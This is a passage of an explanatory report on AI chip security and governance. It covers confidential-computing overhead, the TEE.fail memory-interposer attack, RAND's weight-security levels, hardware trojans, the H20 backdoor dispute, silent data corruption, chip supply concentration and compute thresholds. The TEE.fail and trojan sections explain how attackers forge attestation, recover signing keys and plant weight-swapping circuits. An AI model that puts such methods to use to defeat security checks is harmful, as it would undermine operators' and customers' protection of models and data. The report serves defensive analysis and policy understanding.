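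The training figures are harder to reconcile. The two teams used different models and software, and Verma and Drean ran each test only once per mode. Their largest slowdowns came from LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that updates few weights and so leaves less arithmetic to overlap with the delays. Both teams work for companies that offer confidential computing and would benefit from low figures, which makes the high ones more believable. A developer should probably expect a large training run to lose at least a tenth of its speed.

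### TEE.fail

A server's ordinary memory sits in modules that plug into the motherboard, and current servers use a type called DDR5. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues built an interposer, a small board that connects to a memory module and lets an instrument record the signals passing through. Earlier researchers had estimated that such equipment cost about $170,000, but this team bought theirs second-hand for under $1,000 and assembled it with tweezers and a simple soldering iron.

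The device could watch only one memory channel, and Intel's protection requires a server to have at least 16. The Hacker News (2025) is therefore wrong to describe it as able to inspect all memory traffic in a server. The team modified the operating system so that the data they wanted would use the watched channel. An attacker therefore needs control of the host's software as well as physical access to the machine, and the machine's operator has both.

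What the device records is encrypted, but Intel's and AMD's memory encryption is deterministic, meaning that under a given key, the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. An attacker can therefore recognise repeats without decrypting them. A counter would prevent this, as it does on NVIDIA's host link, but the processor would have to store and check one for every block of memory. Intel's earlier design for personal computers had stronger encryption but could protect only 512 MB. The server version uses weaker encryption so that it can cover as much as a terabyte.

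Recognising repeats was enough to steal the key behind Intel's attestation reports. To sign a report, the processor multiplies a point on a mathematical curve by a secret number k, which it uses only once. The signing program first prepares a small table of multiples, then works through k a few bits at a time and looks up one entry for each group. With groups of four bits, for example, the table has 16 entries and a 256-bit k needs 64 lookups. The team learned which ciphertext corresponded to which entry, so every lookup revealed another piece of k. The finished signature includes two numbers, r and s, that satisfy

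s = (h + r·d) / k mod n

where h is the hash of the signed message, n is a public constant and d is the private key. Once k is known, d is the only unknown left:

d = (s·k − h) / r mod n

The team recovered the key from a single signature, on a fully updated machine that Intel's system rated as trusted. With the key, they could sign a report for any computer, including one with no protection. They also took signing keys from a protected virtual machine on AMD's Zen 5 processors. AMD had added a feature that hides encrypted memory from the operator's software, but it doesn't protect against a probe on the wires.

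*New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses from Nvidia, AMD* explains that NVIDIA's attestation report does not identify the virtual machine that the GPU is serving. An operator can forge the processor's report, pass on a genuine report from a confidential GPU in another computer, and run the customer's work on unprotected hardware. Chuang and colleagues did this without breaking the GPU's own encryption. They tested two applications, one of them a front end for a language model, and both passed NVIDIA's checks.

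Tying the GPU's report to one virtual machine would stop an operator from using a report from another virtual machine's GPU, but it probably would not stop the attack. An operator who can forge the processor's report could run the supposedly protected virtual machine without protection and attach a real GPU in confidential mode. The session keys would then be in memory that the operator can read. Customers therefore depend on the processor's security too, however well NVIDIA protects the GPU.

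The attack also changes how CPU and GPU memory compare on security. A month earlier, Chrapek and colleagues had called CPUs more secure than GPUs, partly because CPUs encrypt their memory and the H100 does not. But someone with a soldering iron can reach a CPU's DDR5 modules far more easily than HBM, which is inside the GPU's package. Gu and colleagues say that trying to probe HBM would very likely destroy the chip.

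### What the chip makers replied

TEE.fail followed two similar attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, on DDR4, the previous type of memory. WireTap also cost under $1,000 and produced a signing key in less than 45 minutes, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the new attack extends WireTap to the company's fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and to Xeon 6. Intel still considers physical attacks of this type out of scope. AMD takes the same position, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD*.

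That position is reasonable for customers who trust a large cloud company to guard its buildings, but less helpful to those who chose confidential computing so that they would not have to trust the operator. Two months before TEE.fail, Nertney and Mandakolathur wrote in NVIDIA's documentation that the company aimed to ensure interposers on PCIe and DDR memory "cannot leak data or code", excluding only "sophisticated physical attacks". A hobbyist can build such an interposer, so that exclusion hardly covers it. But NVIDIA relies on Intel and AMD to encrypt DDR memory, and neither promises to stop an interposer.

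No update can repair the processors already in use. Chuang and colleagues say Intel told them that it cannot change the memory encryption through microcode, the low-level code it can update after sale. Some services have begun to check that a processor is in a known data centre, or to accept only processors on an approved list. Both methods can work, but users must again trust whoever guards the building. Neither helps much when the chip's owner is the one suspected of cheating, as in proposals to make chips report their location or workload.

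Software attacks on protected virtual machines also continue. Gu and colleagues cite 12 studies from 2022 to 2026 that found flaws in them, eight in AMD's version and four in Intel's. Updates can fix many of these flaws, and attestation lets a customer refuse a machine without the updates. Side channels, such as the timing of a model's work, mostly remain open.

### Confidential computing and weight theft

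A thief who can log in as an engineer with access to the weights doesn't need to attack the hardware. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., 2024), a report from the research organisation RAND, identifies 38 ways to steal a model, including using stolen passwords, bribing staff, breaking in and tampering with suppliers. It defines five security levels by the strongest attacker each should stop.

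| Level | Attacker | Rough resources |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable states | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | Those states' top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

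The lower levels mostly require good ordinary security. For developers who want to go further, Nevo and colleagues recommend keeping fewer copies of the weights, giving fewer people access to them and using confidential computing while the model runs. TEE.fail is hard to place on this scale because an amateur could afford the equipment but could not get to the server. A corrupt technician could get to it, and SL3 is the first level that includes insiders among the attackers. From that level up, developers need to combine confidential computing with locked racks and close supervision of the people who open them.

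SL5 would require new hardware. Nevo and colleagues propose devices that hold the weights and release only the model's answers, much as banks use sealed modules that sign messages without revealing the key. They also propose physical limits on how fast data can leave the building. Such limits can work because text takes up far less data than weights. The H100 in the earlier example serves short conversations at 14,000 tokens a second, which is about 56 kilobytes of text a second if each token takes four bytes. If the line out of the building could carry no more than that, a thief would need about two weeks to copy the 70 GB model, even using the whole line.

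Developers have said more about the security level they aim for than the level they meet. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) uses RAND's scale and recommends SL4 for a model that could fully automate the work of AI researchers. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the protections the company had in place when it released Claude Opus 4. These protections include limits on outgoing data and are meant to stop criminal groups and other non-state attackers. Anthropic did not claim that they would stop sophisticated insiders or a state that specifically targeted the company, so they fall short of RAND's SL3, which covers insiders.

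## Can a chip be trusted to do only what it should?

A chip can usually be trusted to do only what it should, but its owner can't confirm this by inspecting it. A modern processor has billions of transistors, and no practical test shows that it carries out its design and nothing else. Researchers have hidden harmful circuits in AI accelerators in the laboratory, though nobody has publicly confirmed a case in the field. Worn or defective circuits are a more common problem, and in the largest training runs they corrupt results every week or two. Healthy chips can also give different results for the same calculation, because they round numbers in a different order.

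### How a hidden circuit could get in

A hardware trojan is circuitry that someone secretly adds to a chip to make it misbehave. *Evil from Within* (Warnecke, Speith et al., 2023) lists who could add one. Chip companies buy ready-made circuit blocks from other firms, and a supplier could hide a trojan in a block it sells. The company's own designers could alter the design files, or an outsider could intercept the files as they pass between firms. The factory could also change the circuit before making it. After the chip is sold, an attacker could tamper with it through a firmware update.

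A chip is usually finished before anyone has trained the model it will run, so an attacker cannot know in advance which weights to change. Warnecke and colleagues solved this with a trojan that does nothing until someone programs it. They added it to a commercial Xilinx accelerator design and ran the design on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. The accelerator ran a model that recognises traffic signs.

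The trojan is in the circuit that loads weights from memory. It compares each address with a short stored list and, if one matches, substitutes its own values before the arithmetic begins. To choose those values, the team trained a second version of the model to read a stop sign as a right-of-way sign whenever a certain pattern covered one-sixteenth of the picture. The training penalised changes to the weights, so few weights changed and the list stayed short.

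With 30 weights replaced, the attack worked on 78% of the test images that carried the pattern. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed at about 94%, the same as for the untouched model on that chip. The trojan enlarged the circuit by 0.24% and did not slow it down. Replacing more weights raised the success rate to only 83%, so the attack was nearly invisible but not fully dependable.

The attacker also needs access to the design and, later, to the finished device in order to copy the model and load the false weights. Warnecke and colleagues think that states and multinational corporations could manage this. In their own test, they loaded the weights by reprogramming the FPGA, but an ordinary chip would need a hidden input. A large language model might also need many more replaced weights, all of which the trojan would have to store.

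*Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks* (Clements and Lao, 2018) had already shown that tampering with an average of 0.03% of the neurons in one layer could make a network that reads handwritten digits give a chosen wrong answer to a chosen input. Both results come from researchers attacking their own systems. The lack of confirmed cases in the field is only mildly reassuring, since a good trojan is built to escape notice and few people look for one.

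### What inspection and signatures can establish

To inspect a finished chip, a laboratory has to strip it layer by layer, photograph each layer with an electron microscope and reconstruct the circuit from the pictures. Someone then has to recognise a few harmful gates in a design they have never seen. The inspection destroys the chip, and a clean result applies only to that chip. If the factory added the trojan, inspectors can compare the chip with the original design, but the comparison won't reveal a trojan added by the designer or a supplier, because the original design contains it too.

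Firmware is easier to check. NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs check its signature as they start, a process called secure boot. A valid signature shows that someone with the manufacturer's key approved the code and that nobody has changed it since. Secure boot should therefore stop a shipper or a cloud operator from installing altered firmware.

A valid firmware signature doesn't show that the approved code is harmless. A dishonest employee, or a government with power over the company, could get bad code signed. An old version with a known flaw also keeps its valid signature, so the chip needs a separate rule against going back to it. Signature checks also don't cover the circuits underneath the firmware. The trojan in the Xilinx design would pass all of these checks, and a check of the model file, because it changes neither the firmware nor the stored weights.

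Warnecke and colleagues suggest publishing chip designs so that outsiders can examine them, or vetting everyone who handles them. Either way, the buyer still has to trust the factory. They also note that software could shuffle the order in which it sends weights to the chip. This would prevent their trojan from finding the weights it targets, but would not reveal the trojan's presence.

### The dispute over the H20

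The best-known accusation against an AI chip concerns the H20, NVIDIA's chip for China. On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned NVIDIA to explain "backdoor" risks in the H20. A backdoor is a hidden way to reach or control a chip from outside. About two weeks earlier, the US government had allowed H20 sales to China to resume, according to CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*.

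In a statement quoted by TRT World, the regulator gave two grounds. US lawmakers had called for exported chips to carry tracking features, and American AI experts had revealed that NVIDIA's chips had "mature" technology for tracking, location and remote shutdown. The regulator didn't name the experts, present any test results or describe the mechanism. The quoted claim is about NVIDIA's chips in general, although Caixin's *CX Briefing* (2025) reported it as a claim that the technology was built into the H20. The lawmakers' demand is also weak evidence, since if anything it suggests they believed the chips did not yet have such features.

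NVIDIA denied the claim the same day. It told a Chinese newspaper that its chips had no backdoors and gave nobody remote access or control, according to Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*. NVIDIA later argued in a longer reply, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, that a built-in kill switch would be a permanent flaw for hackers to exploit. It cited the Clipper Chip, a 1993 US encryption chip with built-in government access, in which researchers found serious weaknesses. It also distinguished hidden controls from optional software that the owner can turn off.

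These are good reasons for a company not to build a backdoor, but they don't show that NVIDIA hasn't built one. The post contained no test data or outside audit. NVIDIA's denial is more believable because the company would have a great deal to lose if anyone found a backdoor, but an outsider could not check either side's account. Ordinary use would not rule out a hidden shutdown command, because the command does nothing until someone sends it. Even a full audit would cover only the firmware that existed at the time, and a later signed update could add new functions.

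Geopolitechs notes that a summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law. The regulator had asked for documents, which was not in itself a finding that the H20 was unsafe.

### Silent data corruption

Silent data corruption occurs when faulty hardware produces a wrong result without raising an error. Google, Meta and Alibaba first reported it in large fleets of ordinary server processors, according to *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026). *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) reports that Meta found it in roughly one machine in 1,000. ZenML, a software company that summarised Meta's later work on AI hardware, gives a similar rate of one fault per 1,000 devices, compared with one per million for the older problem of cosmic rays flipping bits.

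If one in 1,000 chips is faulty, a cluster of 16,000 GPUs would contain about 16 faulty ones. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Meta trained Llama 3 on that many GPUs, hardware failures occurred every 2.78 hours, and Meta attributed about 1.4% of them to silent data corruption. That is about one corruption failure every eight days. Google estimated one every one to two weeks for its Gemini models.

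ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, has published the most detailed measurements. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs during 35 million GPU-hours of the company's training jobs. At that rate, a job on 10,000 GPUs would also have about one incident every eight days. Only three of the 18 caused a visible failure, such as an invalid number in the loss (the measure of the model's error). An operator who counts only interrupted runs, as in the Llama 3 figure, therefore probably misses most of the corruption.

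Chips can also develop faults after they enter service. Zheng and colleagues studied 23 defective GPUs at ByteDance. A quarter of the faults appeared in tests before the chips entered service, but 40% appeared after about a year of use. The chip's vendor suspects that heavy use slowly changes the electrical resistance of some circuits. The defective chips had normal temperatures, clock speeds and ECC error counts. ECC missed the faults because it protects stored data, and these faults were in the arithmetic. Lei and colleagues did find one case in which a single bit flipped in HBM and ECC failed to detect it.

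The effect on a model depends on where the fault occurs. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) describes training runs on real faulty machines from a cloud provider. Wrong values were generally rare, but some were off by large factors. One wrong value can spread because the chips in a training job combine their results at every step.

*TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu et al., 2026) injected faults into two small language models to see which ones did lasting harm. Faults in most of the forward pass made the loss jump, but the damage faded as training went on. But corrupting the queries and keys, the numbers that a model compares to decide which earlier tokens matter, barely moved the loss at first and left the largest difference at the end. The faults were much heavier than real chips would produce, with 100,000 numbers corrupted at a time in 1% of the training steps, so the ranking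 of faults is more informative than the size of the damage. Computing the queries and keys twice, along with some checks that need less computation, slowed training by 1.65 to 6.76%.

### How operators find a faulty chip

The usual way to find defective GPUs is to stop the job and run stress tests, but Zheng and colleagues found that these tests missed over 60% of them. In a trial by Lei and colleagues, the manufacturer's diagnostics caught only two of eight bad machines. All eight had passed stress tests before entering service, so they were harder to catch than average. An earlier ByteDance study put the detection rate at about 70%.

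Such tests fail because many faults appear only with certain operations and numbers. Lei and colleagues ran the same small training job 50 times on one defective GPU, and the loss went wrong in one run. They traced the fault to a matrix multiplication, which they then repeated 920,000 times. The correct value was −8.58 × 10²⁰, but the chip occasionally returned a value close to zero, a large number with the wrong sign, or infinity.

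It is better to check the real work as it happens. Suppose the chip multiplies matrices A and B to get C. Adding up each row of C should give the same column of numbers as adding up each row of B first and then multiplying A by the result. If **1** is a column of ones, this is

(A·B)·**1** = A·(B·**1**)

For matrices of 4,000 by 4,000, the full product takes 64 billion multiplications, while the multiplication by A on the right takes 16 million, so the check adds little computation. But with 16-bit numbers, rounding alone makes the two sides differ, even on a healthy chip. Lei and colleagues avoided this problem by adding up the more precise 32-bit values that the matrix unit holds before it rounds its output. When they used 16-bit values instead, errors had to be about 10,000 times as large before the check caught them reliably.

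The system reruns any suspicious piece of work while the GPU would otherwise be idle and compares the two results bit by bit. It also compares the results of steps that training software already computes twice to save memory, and this comparison found 12 of the 18 incidents. To save time, it applies the row-sum check to only a sample of operations. The whole system slowed training by 0.86%.

When a training job goes wrong, Zheng and colleagues return to the last saved copy of the model, split the cluster in half, give both halves the same data and look for the first point where their results differ. This works only if healthy chips produce identical results, so ByteDance's training software runs every operation in a fixed order. That added less than 0.01% to the time per step and cut debugging time by 70%. Engineers could not diagnose the fault by repeating the job on a smaller cluster, because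 changing the number of GPUs shifted the loss more than a defective GPU did.

### Why correct chips disagree

The order of additions matters because the chip rounds after each one. The common 16-bit format with ten fraction bits can represent 2048 and 2050 but not 2049, which is exactly halfway between them. The standard rule for such ties rounds it down to 2048. So the same three numbers have two different sums:

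(2048 + 1) + 1 = 2048

2048 + (1 + 1) = 2050

Neither chip that produces these answers is faulty. A GPU splits long sums among many circuits and then combines the parts, and a different split changes the order in which the numbers are added.

On a server that answers many users at once, the split often depends on the batch size. *LLM-42* (2026) describes how the tiny differences pass from layer to layer and sometimes change a token, even when the server always picks the most likely one. Every later token may then differ too, so the same prompt can get different answers depending on how many other people are using the service. According to *DiFR* (2025), other users' tokens can also affect which experts handle a given token in a mixture of experts.

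In 2025, Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab argued that the same request can get different answers mainly because the server keeps changing the batch size, rather than because of the unpredictable timing of parallel circuits, which engineers used to blame. As *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, they found that the individual programs on the GPU can give the same result every time for inputs of the same size. The team wrote replacement programs that add in the same order at every batch size, so a request gets the same answer whatever else the server is doing.

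These replacements make matrix multiplication about 20% slower, according to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026). This slowdown is much larger than ByteDance's for training, probably because a training job normally keeps the same batch size throughout and needs only one fixed order. *LLM-42* proposes a faster method for servers, which generates tokens at full speed and then verifies them in a fixed order.

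The Thinking Machines method gives repeatable answers only on one type of GPU. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* describes a system that produces identical bits on different types by restricting all arithmetic to one operation that an international standard defines exactly. Hawkeye, an earlier system for bit-identical results, was about ten times slower than normal. Exact agreement between chips would make it easier to check what work a chip has done by recomputing it.

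### Telling the causes apart

Engineers can first rule out rounding by fixing the software, the batch and the order of additions. Two healthy chips of the same type should then agree to the last bit. Any remaining difference may still come from a software bug. One of the alarms at ByteDance came from a training program that had written data outside its own area of memory.

A hardware fault usually affects only one device, and sometimes only one part of it. Lei and colleagues traced one fault to a single matrix unit, whose errors formed a regular pattern in the output. Neighboring circuits gave correct results on the same inputs. This is good evidence of a defect, but a trojan in a single chip could behave in much the same way, causing errors only on rare inputs and triggering no alarm. The bit flips that a Rowhammer attack causes in memory could do the same. The operator would probably just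 replace the card, which would fix the problem without revealing its cause.

A trojan in the original design would be harder to find, because every chip of that type would have it. Two chips that received the attacker's trigger would give the same wrong answer, so comparing them would not reveal the trojan. The owner would have to compare the chip with one of a different design, and their results could differ because of ordinary rounding unless both used arithmetic that gives identical bits. Even then, the test would reveal the trojan only if it happened to include the trigger.

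## Who makes AI chips, and does their concentration make AI easier to oversee?

Very few companies can make advanced AI chips, and some steps depend almost entirely on a single company. This helps governments oversee the largest AI projects, because nobody can assemble tens of thousands of accelerators without those companies' products. It helps much less with small projects, and the computing power needed for any given ability keeps falling.

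### One accelerator, from design to data centre

NVIDIA designs accelerators such as Rubin and sends the designs to another company to manufacture. The research group Epoch AI estimates that NVIDIA's chips made up 62.5% of the AI computing power that the major chipmakers shipped between April and June 2026, and Google's made up 25.4%, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google*. In the last quarter of 2025, AMD and Amazon each had about 5% of shipments and China's Huawei had about 3%, based on figures in Voronoi's *Ranked The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. Google develops its TPUs with two design specialists, Broadcom and MediaTek. Meta and Microsoft also design AI chips, but Epoch AI says they produce far fewer than Google and Amazon.

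NVIDIA's lead looks smaller when measured in chips instead of computing power. UDN's *輝達霸權拉警報！2027年AI加速器市占恐剩33% Google急追* (2026) reports a forecast by DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese research firm, that NVIDIA will supply 33.1% of 2027's 26 million accelerators. The firm expects custom chips to make up about 60%, including over 8 million from Google and over 3 million from Amazon. The two measures differ partly because NVIDIA's chips are more powerful. Its Rubin does nearly four times as many 8-bit operations a second as Google's Ironwood and seven times as many as Amazon's Trainium3.

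The manufacturer prints the design onto silicon wafers, layer by layer, with lithography machines. Each machine projects a pattern of light onto a light-sensitive film, which then guides the etching of the material below. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, whose wavelength is about a fourteenth of that used by the previous generation of machines. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes EUV machines. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, write that the machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop. They also cite an argument that manufacturers could make high-end chips without EUV, though much less efficiently.

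TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most of NVIDIA's processors and also supplies NVIDIA's rivals. It took 72.5% of contract chipmakers' revenue in the second quarter of 2026, ahead of Samsung with 5.9% and China's SMIC with 5.4%, according to The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Those figures include simple, older chips. Sastry and colleagues put TSMC's share of the more advanced processes at about 90% in 2020, with Samsung making the rest. Money.bg's *TSMC разширява агресивно производството на най-модерните си чипове* (2026) reports that TSMC could make nearly 150,000 wafers a month with its 3-nanometre process in the first half of 2026 and was on track to reach 180,000 in the autumn.

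SK hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States dominate the HBM market. SK hynix is NVIDIA's main supplier. Kim (2026), in *삼성 이어 마이크론도 “HBM4 매출 10억달러 돌파…생산 극대화 집중*, put Micron's HBM share in the mid-teens in June, which leaves roughly 85% for the two Korean firms. The same three companies took 88% of revenue from all types of DRAM in the third quarter, and China's CXMT took 9%, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026).

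TSMC then joins the processor and memory using a method called CoWoS. The company sets them side by side on an interposer, a thin slice of silicon with very fine wiring, and mounts the interposer on a base that connects to the circuit board. DIGITIMES expects TSMC to package 85.8% of high-end accelerators in 2027, according to UDN's *2027年先進封裝晶片由台積電主導 CoWoS 外溢帶動 OSAT 需求增5.5倍*. DIGITIMES also expects TSMC's customers to need 2.165 million CoWoS wafers that year, or about one for every ten accelerators.

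Server assembly is less concentrated. Celestica is Google's main partner for complete racks, and DIGITIMES expects Foxconn to take on up to a tenth of that work from late 2027. Wistron builds the GPU modules for AMD's new rack, and Sanmina and Wistron's affiliate Wiwynn assemble the full rack.

Most of the finished machines go to a few cloud companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned over 70% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Google alone had about a quarter. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips or machines they rented abroad. The five American companies' share was 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count.

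Many leading AI developers rent their chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI that add up to the equivalent of 6.1 million H100s, about 30% of the world total. OpenAI and Anthropic accounted for almost half of the five companies' total and owned very little of it.

### The tightest steps in 2026

The shortages that held back chip production in 2026 were mainly in TSMC's factories and in memory, even though ASML is the only supplier of its machines. Chen (2026), in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*, reported that TSMC could not meet demand for its two newest processes or for packaging in the third quarter. Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, expects memory to stay scarce beyond 2027.

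Estimates of packaging capacity vary. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* puts capacity at over 106,000 wafers a month in 2026, with a target of 227,000 in 2027. TecnoAndroid's *TSMC CoWoS* (2026) puts it at 130,000 at the end of 2026 and 260,000 only at the end of 2028. Both estimates come from the trade press and unnamed industry sources, so it is unclear how fast the shortage will ease. Tools that used to arrive in three to six months now take up to eight months. Tom's Hardware reports that a Rubin chip could take seven times as long to test as a Hopper.

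How long a newcomer would need depends on the step:

- **Design** is the quickest, at two to three years by Hooker's estimate.
- **Packaging** takes an established chip company one to two years. GlobalFoundries agreed in October 2026 to make interposers for TSMC in the United States and expects to increase production in the first half of 2028. Intel has its own packaging method, and Amazon plans to use it for some Trainium3 chips in the first half of 2027.
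- **HBM** takes years even for firms that already make memory. Micron, the world's third-largest memory maker, is still trying to raise its HBM share to about 20%.
- **Advanced fabrication** would probably take a newcomer a decade or more. Samsung has made chips for decades and still has trouble producing enough working ones with its newest process. TSMC will spend about $62 billion on plant and equipment in 2026, according to UDN's *純晶圓代工 台積電連連稱霸！連續兩季拿下73%市占率* (2026).
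- **EUV lithography** would probably take longest, judging by how long ASML needed.

### What concentration puts at risk

A flaw in NVIDIA's products could affect most of the world's AI computing, depending on where the flaw is. Hardware flaws, such as those behind Rowhammer and the leak between H100 partitions, tend to affect only one generation or one type of memory. Driver flaws like those GPUBreach used, or the theft of NVIDIA's firmware-signing keys, could affect several generations at once. Neither would affect Google's TPUs, so custom chips make the world's AI computing more resilient.

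Custom chips give much less protection against disruption in Taiwan, because TSMC makes most of them too. TSMC does all its advanced packaging in Taiwan, and TecnoAndroid reports that even wafers from its Arizona factory must be flown there. A war, blockade or major earthquake could therefore stop most of the world's supply of new accelerators. Analysts cited by TecnoAndroid expect Intel's packaging lines to handle the equivalent of 15,000 to 20,000 wafers a month in 2027, less than a tenth of TSMC's target.

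Existing chips would keep working, so AI services would continue, but their growth would slow sharply. Voronoi's figures imply that the five main designers shipped the equivalent of 4.5 million H100s in the last quarter of 2025, more than a fifth of all AI computing power at the end of the year. Developers who had planned around that rate of growth would have to ration the computing power they had.

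Concentration also gives companies and governments power over who can build AI. When TSMC is short of capacity, it must choose among customers, and Chen reports that NVIDIA and Apple get the most. Buyers who want more than their original share may pay up to 25% extra. Google rents chips to Anthropic, a competitor. NVIDIA invests in some of its customers. NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Faces A New Challenge* cites a JPMorgan report that NVIDIA spent 58% of its operating cash flow over three quarters on equity investments and acquisitions. Governments can restrict sales by firms that operate in their countries, and the United States already does.

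### The case for overseeing AI through its hardware

Sastry and colleagues argue that the same concentration makes computing power a good place to regulate AI. Regulators could use records of chips and data centres to see who is building large models. They could also steer computing power towards useful projects and stop dangerous ones. The other ingredients of AI are harder to control because people can copy them. As an example, Sastry and colleagues cite the US government's failed attempt in the 1970s to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm. They say computing power is different because regulators can detect it, measure it and deny people access to it, and because few companies supply it.

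The largest AI data centres are easy for regulators to detect because they need a lot of power, cooling and land. The world's AI chips drew over 10 gigawatts at the start of 2026, about twice as much as New York City, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). OpenAI alone used 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. But important models don't always need sites that large. Sastry and colleagues give a figure of 10.2 kilowatts for a server with eight H100s. At that rate, the 2,048 chips that trained DeepSeek-V3 would have drawn about 2.6 megawatts, which an ordinary data centre could supply. Satellite images also can't show whether the chips in a building are training a new model or answering users' questions.

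AI chips are **excludable** because only one customer can use a given chip's capacity at a time, and whoever holds the chip can cut a user off. This makes the cloud company a useful point of control, but less so when the suspect owns the chips, since no one can take them back remotely. Governments can block sales, but smugglers evade the bans. Epoch AI cites an estimate that over 100,000 NVIDIA chips reached China illegally in 2024. Chips also last for several years, so a ban on new sales leaves existing machines running.

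AI chips are **quantifiable** because anyone can count them and look up their specifications. Adding up the world's supply is harder because makers don't consistently publish their sales. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives most of its estimates with a range whose top is about twice its bottom. It converts every chip into H100 equivalents by comparing peak 8-bit rates. Like the TPP score, this measure therefore suits training better than inference. A developer can calculate the compute used in one training run quite accurately, but a regulator would have to trust the developer's records or find a way to check them.

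The property that has held up best is that few companies make AI chips. NVIDIA's customers are looking for other suppliers, and JPMorgan puts NVIDIA's share of leading developers' future computing deals at 39%, down from over 80% in 2023–2025. But TSMC still makes most of the alternatives, and it depends on ASML. If those two companies cooperated, a regulator could learn about nearly every advanced accelerator outside China. In China, Huawei already supplied 28% of the accelerators sold in the first half of 2026, according to The Standard's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* (2026).

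The four properties help governments that can get information from chipmakers and cloud companies to oversee large projects. These properties don't show whether a model is dangerous, because compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do.

### Training-compute thresholds in law

Lawmakers have used compute to decide which models deserve extra scrutiny. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level, or of learning that it will. The developer then has to test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. A developer can argue that its model doesn't pose systemic risk, and the Commission can decide that a model below the threshold does.

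President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, because of fears about biological weapons. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's 2025 law on frontier AI also uses a threshold of 10^26, and counts operations used in fine-tuning as well as in the original training.

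The rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token shows what these numbers mean. The 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier example would cross the EU threshold after

10^25 ÷ (6 × 70 billion) ≈ 24 trillion tokens

A run of 10^25 FLOP would keep 10,000 chips busy for a month at the speed DeepSeek reported for V3, 385 trillion FLOP/s per chip. A run of 10^26 FLOP would need 100,000 chips for the same time. Sastry and colleagues write that renting enough computing power for the larger run would cost at least $100 million, but the prices and speeds they assume give about $520 million. On those assumptions, $100 million would pay for roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is their figure for GPT-4.

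A compute threshold filters out small developers, who know that they are exempt, and a developer can calculate the compute for a run before anyone can test the finished model. But the largest companies can now pass these thresholds quickly. If OpenAI had used all the chips it had at the end of 2025 for one run at DeepSeek's speed per chip, it would have reached 10^26 FLOP in about 41 hours. A threshold for individual runs also doesn't cover much of the other work that developers do. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than to the final training of its models.

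### When the same ability needs less compute

The main objection to thresholds is that researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of r each year, the time it takes to fall tenfold is

t = ln 10 ÷ ln r

This gives 2.1 years with r = 3 and 1.3 years with r = 6. The table follows an ability that needs 10^26 FLOP today, assuming each chip keeps running at DeepSeek's speed.

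| Training compute | Chips needed for a 30-day run | Years until this is enough, at 3× a year | At 6× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 100,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 10,000 | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 1,000 | 4.2 | 2.6 |
| 10^23 FLOP | 100 | 6.3 | 3.9 |

So if a regulator set a threshold at 10^26 to catch a particular danger, it would miss models with the same ability within a year. After about four years, a company with 1,000 chips could train one. Cheaper chips would shorten these times further. At the threefold rate, the cost of training such a model would fall tenfold in 1.6 years if each dollar also bought 1.4 times as many operations every year.

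Lowering the threshold to keep up would cover more and more developers, many with harmless models. Even an unchanged threshold would cover more developers over time, as chips get cheaper and companies train larger models. Sastry and colleagues recommend reviewing thresholds at least once a year, but a review can't remove this conflict.

Their main reply is that the most capable models will still need the most compute. Better algorithms help the largest developers too, and those developers keep adding chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold from the end of 2023 to the end of 2025. New abilities should therefore appear first at a few large companies, where regulators can look for them. The table gives an idea of how long society has to prepare before smaller groups catch up.

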